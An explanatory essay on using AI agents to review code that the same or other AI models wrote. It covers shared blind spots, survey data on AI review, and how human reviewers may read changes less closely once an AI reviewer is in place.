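People often use the same AI system to write code and to review it. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 people in the US and Europe, reported by Inc. Russia, 47% said their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote.

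The author and the reviewer could make the same error for different reasons. If neither has been told about the promise of store credit, both will accept a total of zero, as would another company's model or a person without that information. If the model wrongly treats a function as behaving the same way in two languages, it may make that mistake when writing the code and again when reviewing it. And if the reviewer sees the author's reasoning, it may accept an argument that is plausible but wrong.

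Each of these needs a different remedy. Starting the reviewer in a new session, as the Claude Code team does, hides the author's reasoning but doesn't change what the model has learned. Another company's model might catch a false assumption, unless both models learned it from the same sources. Either model would need the shop's terms to find out about the store credit.

An agent that checks its own work before opening a pull request has already fixed the faults it could easily recognise. The remaining faults are ones it tends to overlook, so they are harder for the same model to find in a second review. It may still find some, because its output varies from run to run.

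Real projects give only indirect evidence about how much this matters. In the port of Bun, the 19 known regressions got past both the tests and Claude's reviews of its own work. This shows that same-model review misses faults, but no other model reviewed the same code for comparison. @IT reports that the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that needed reverting fell by over 40%. These figures come from Anthropic and cover a team whose code Claude mostly writes and reviews. They are evidence against a sharp fall in quality, but they don't separate the effect of review from the effects of better models or tests.

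A fair test would have two models review faults that each of them had made. These results are invented:

| Reviewer | Finds this share of A's faults | Finds this share of B's faults |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 45% |

If researchers tested only model A, they couldn't tell whether it was blind to its own faults or its faults were harder to find. But here model B finds more of A's faults than of its own, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both rows. A pattern like this would show that each model, when reviewing, tends to miss the kinds of faults it introduces when writing code. Zhong and colleagues counted who reviewed whom but didn't measure missed defects, so their data can't be used for this test.

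### An extra check, or a reason to read less?

The case for AI review starts with the shortage of human attention. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argues that code review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, and that better coding agents don't change this on their own. An AI reviewer can examine every patch, including those that would otherwise get no review. It can also help people decide where to look. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes having Claude Code or Codex sort through batches of incoming pull requests for his open-source projects.

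If an AI reviewer handles simple mistakes, human reviewers could concentrate on whether a change is a good idea. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. When asked whether their reviewing had shifted towards things like design and intent, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed. Developers also reported that AI review improved quality and speed.

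However, developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. AI review may still save time, because the teams with the longest queues may be the most eager to use it. Developers also worried about relying on it too much. The survey records their opinions, so it can't show whether they found more or fewer defects with AI review.

Some teams already read less of the code they review. Foma quotes a team lead at Linear, a project-management software company, who no longer reads diffs line by line because agents mostly handle the search for bugs. The Claude Code team uses an AI classifier to sort changes by risk, and those it rates as low-risk can be merged without human approval if they pass the automated reviews. In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said that people still check most or all AI-written code by hand, but 58% said they understand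 only its general intent.

When an AI also reviews a change, a person can read it less carefully without letting more defects through. Suppose the person finds 45% of the defects and the AI reviewer independently finds 30%. Together they find 61.5% (1 − 0.55 × 0.7). If the person then reads less carefully and finds only 21%, the two together still find about 45% (1 − 0.79 × 0.7), as many as the person did alone. The team saves some of the person's time but finds no more defects than it did without the AI reviewer, which may be a reasonable choice.

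But that calculation holds only if the AI reviewer is equally good at finding every kind of defect. It may find almost none of the defects that depend on an unwritten promise to customers. If the person's detection rate for those defects also falls from 45% to 21%, the share that escapes rises from 55% to 79%. How much is lost depends on which checks people stop doing. They lose little if they stop looking for swapped variables but still ask what customers expect. If they approve the change because the AI reviewer found nothing, they have done neither check.

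Changing when the AI review happens may help. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after human reviewers have submitted their own, so that the comments can't steer their first reading. This would take more time. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers go through AI review before submitting a change, which would remove some defects before a colleague sees it. The reviewer would then start without a list of places to look, but might still be less careful knowing that an AI system had already checked the code.
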